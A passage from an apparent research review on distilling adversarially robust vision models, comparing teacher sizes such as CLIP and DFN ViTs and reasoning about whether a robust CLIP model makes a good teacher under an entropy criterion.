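| CLIP ViT-L | 304 million | 36.94 | 30.29 | 34.55 |
| DFN ViT-L | 304 million | 35.48 | 31.34 | 37.55 |
| CLIP ViT-B | 86 million | 34.65 | 30.95 | 36.56 |
| DFN ViT-B | 86 million | 33.77 | 30.45 | 39.65 |

The teachers' question-answering scores span five points, but the students' scores span only one, which is too narrow a range to rank the teachers. The range is narrow partly because of the tests. On one of them, eight of the 11 students paired with Qwen2-0.5B scored exactly 50.25%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question.

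The ImageNet results are clearer. The ViT-Tiny did best with one of the two smallest teachers and worst with the largest, a gap of 14 points. Larger students were less sensitive to teacher size. For example, a Swin-T reached 52.67% with the large DFN teacher and 52.89% with the base one.

Tuchinda and colleagues suggest that small students can't reproduce the features of a large encoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured the similarity between student and teacher features on ImageNet as 0.785 with CLIP ViT-B as teacher and 0.684 with ViT-L. Training for 96 epochs instead of 32 raised ImageNet accuracy to over 40%, but question-answering scores stayed between 30 and 32.

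The loss function seems to matter too. When Tuchinda and colleagues used only a KL loss, the ViT-Tiny scored 32.09% on ImageNet with the large DFN teacher and 27.32% with the base one, the reverse of the order in the table. A larger CLIP teacher also clearly helped the students in Discrete Adversarial Distillation on renditions and sketches. The table's result probably applies mainly to very small students and one family of losses.

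### What this may mean for a CLIP teacher

None of these studies tested a CLIP teacher for adversarial robustness while measuring its entropy, so everything in this subsection is inference.

CLIP's size alone doesn't rule it out as a teacher. The ViT-L/14 image encoder is larger than a WRN-70-16 and smaller than the WRN-94-16, which has 366 million parameters, and conventional teachers in that range varied from good to bad.

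Confidence is a more serious concern. The factor of 100 in CLIP's softmax makes its probabilities sharp, and TeCoA then trains them toward hard labels. There are also many images on which a large robust CLIP could mislead a small student. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests at 2/255, FARE's ViT-L/14 classified 52.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly and its ViT-B/32 classified 29.6%, so the large model must have been right on at least 32% of the images the small one got wrong. If the large model puts nearly all its probability on one class for those images, it resembles the bad teacher in the theory, but if it spreads the probability over several classes, it may be a good one.

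An ordinary CLIP teacher that labels only clean images could be worse in this respect, because its confidence doesn't depend on whether any model can classify the image under attack. That would fit Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, in which an RSLAD student with a non-robust teacher did worse than the same network with plain adversarial training. HPT-GPD goes further and picks a teacher because the student's adversarial examples don't fool it, which is close to the pattern Lee and Chung associate with failure.

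Yet HPT-GPD reported gains over TeCoA, and Luo and colleagues also found that a clean CLIP teacher helped. Two differences could explain this:

- Robust overfitting takes time. Lee and Chung train for 200 epochs, and the damage appears after they cut the learning rate at epoch 100. HPT-GPD and MOO-AD train for ten epochs from pretrained weights, which may be too few for the student to memorise much.
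- CLIP studies use small radii, where the effect nearly disappeared on CIFAR-10. This is weaker reassurance than it seems, since ImageNet is much harder. On TinyImageNet at 8/255, a quarter of the 100,000 training images were unlearnable for a PreActResNet-18.

The CLIP students' gains on unfamiliar datasets also fall outside the theory, which covers only new images from the training distribution.

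Checking some of this with the entropy criterion before the full comparison would take little compute. It needs one adversarially trained student, the images that the student gets wrong, and one pass of each candidate teacher over attacked versions of those images. A robust CLIP and a conventional teacher of equal robust accuracy could be compared this way on ImageNet at 4/255. The temperature would have to be chosen carefully, because raising it increases CLIP's entropy on every image, including those that the student could learn from a confident answer.
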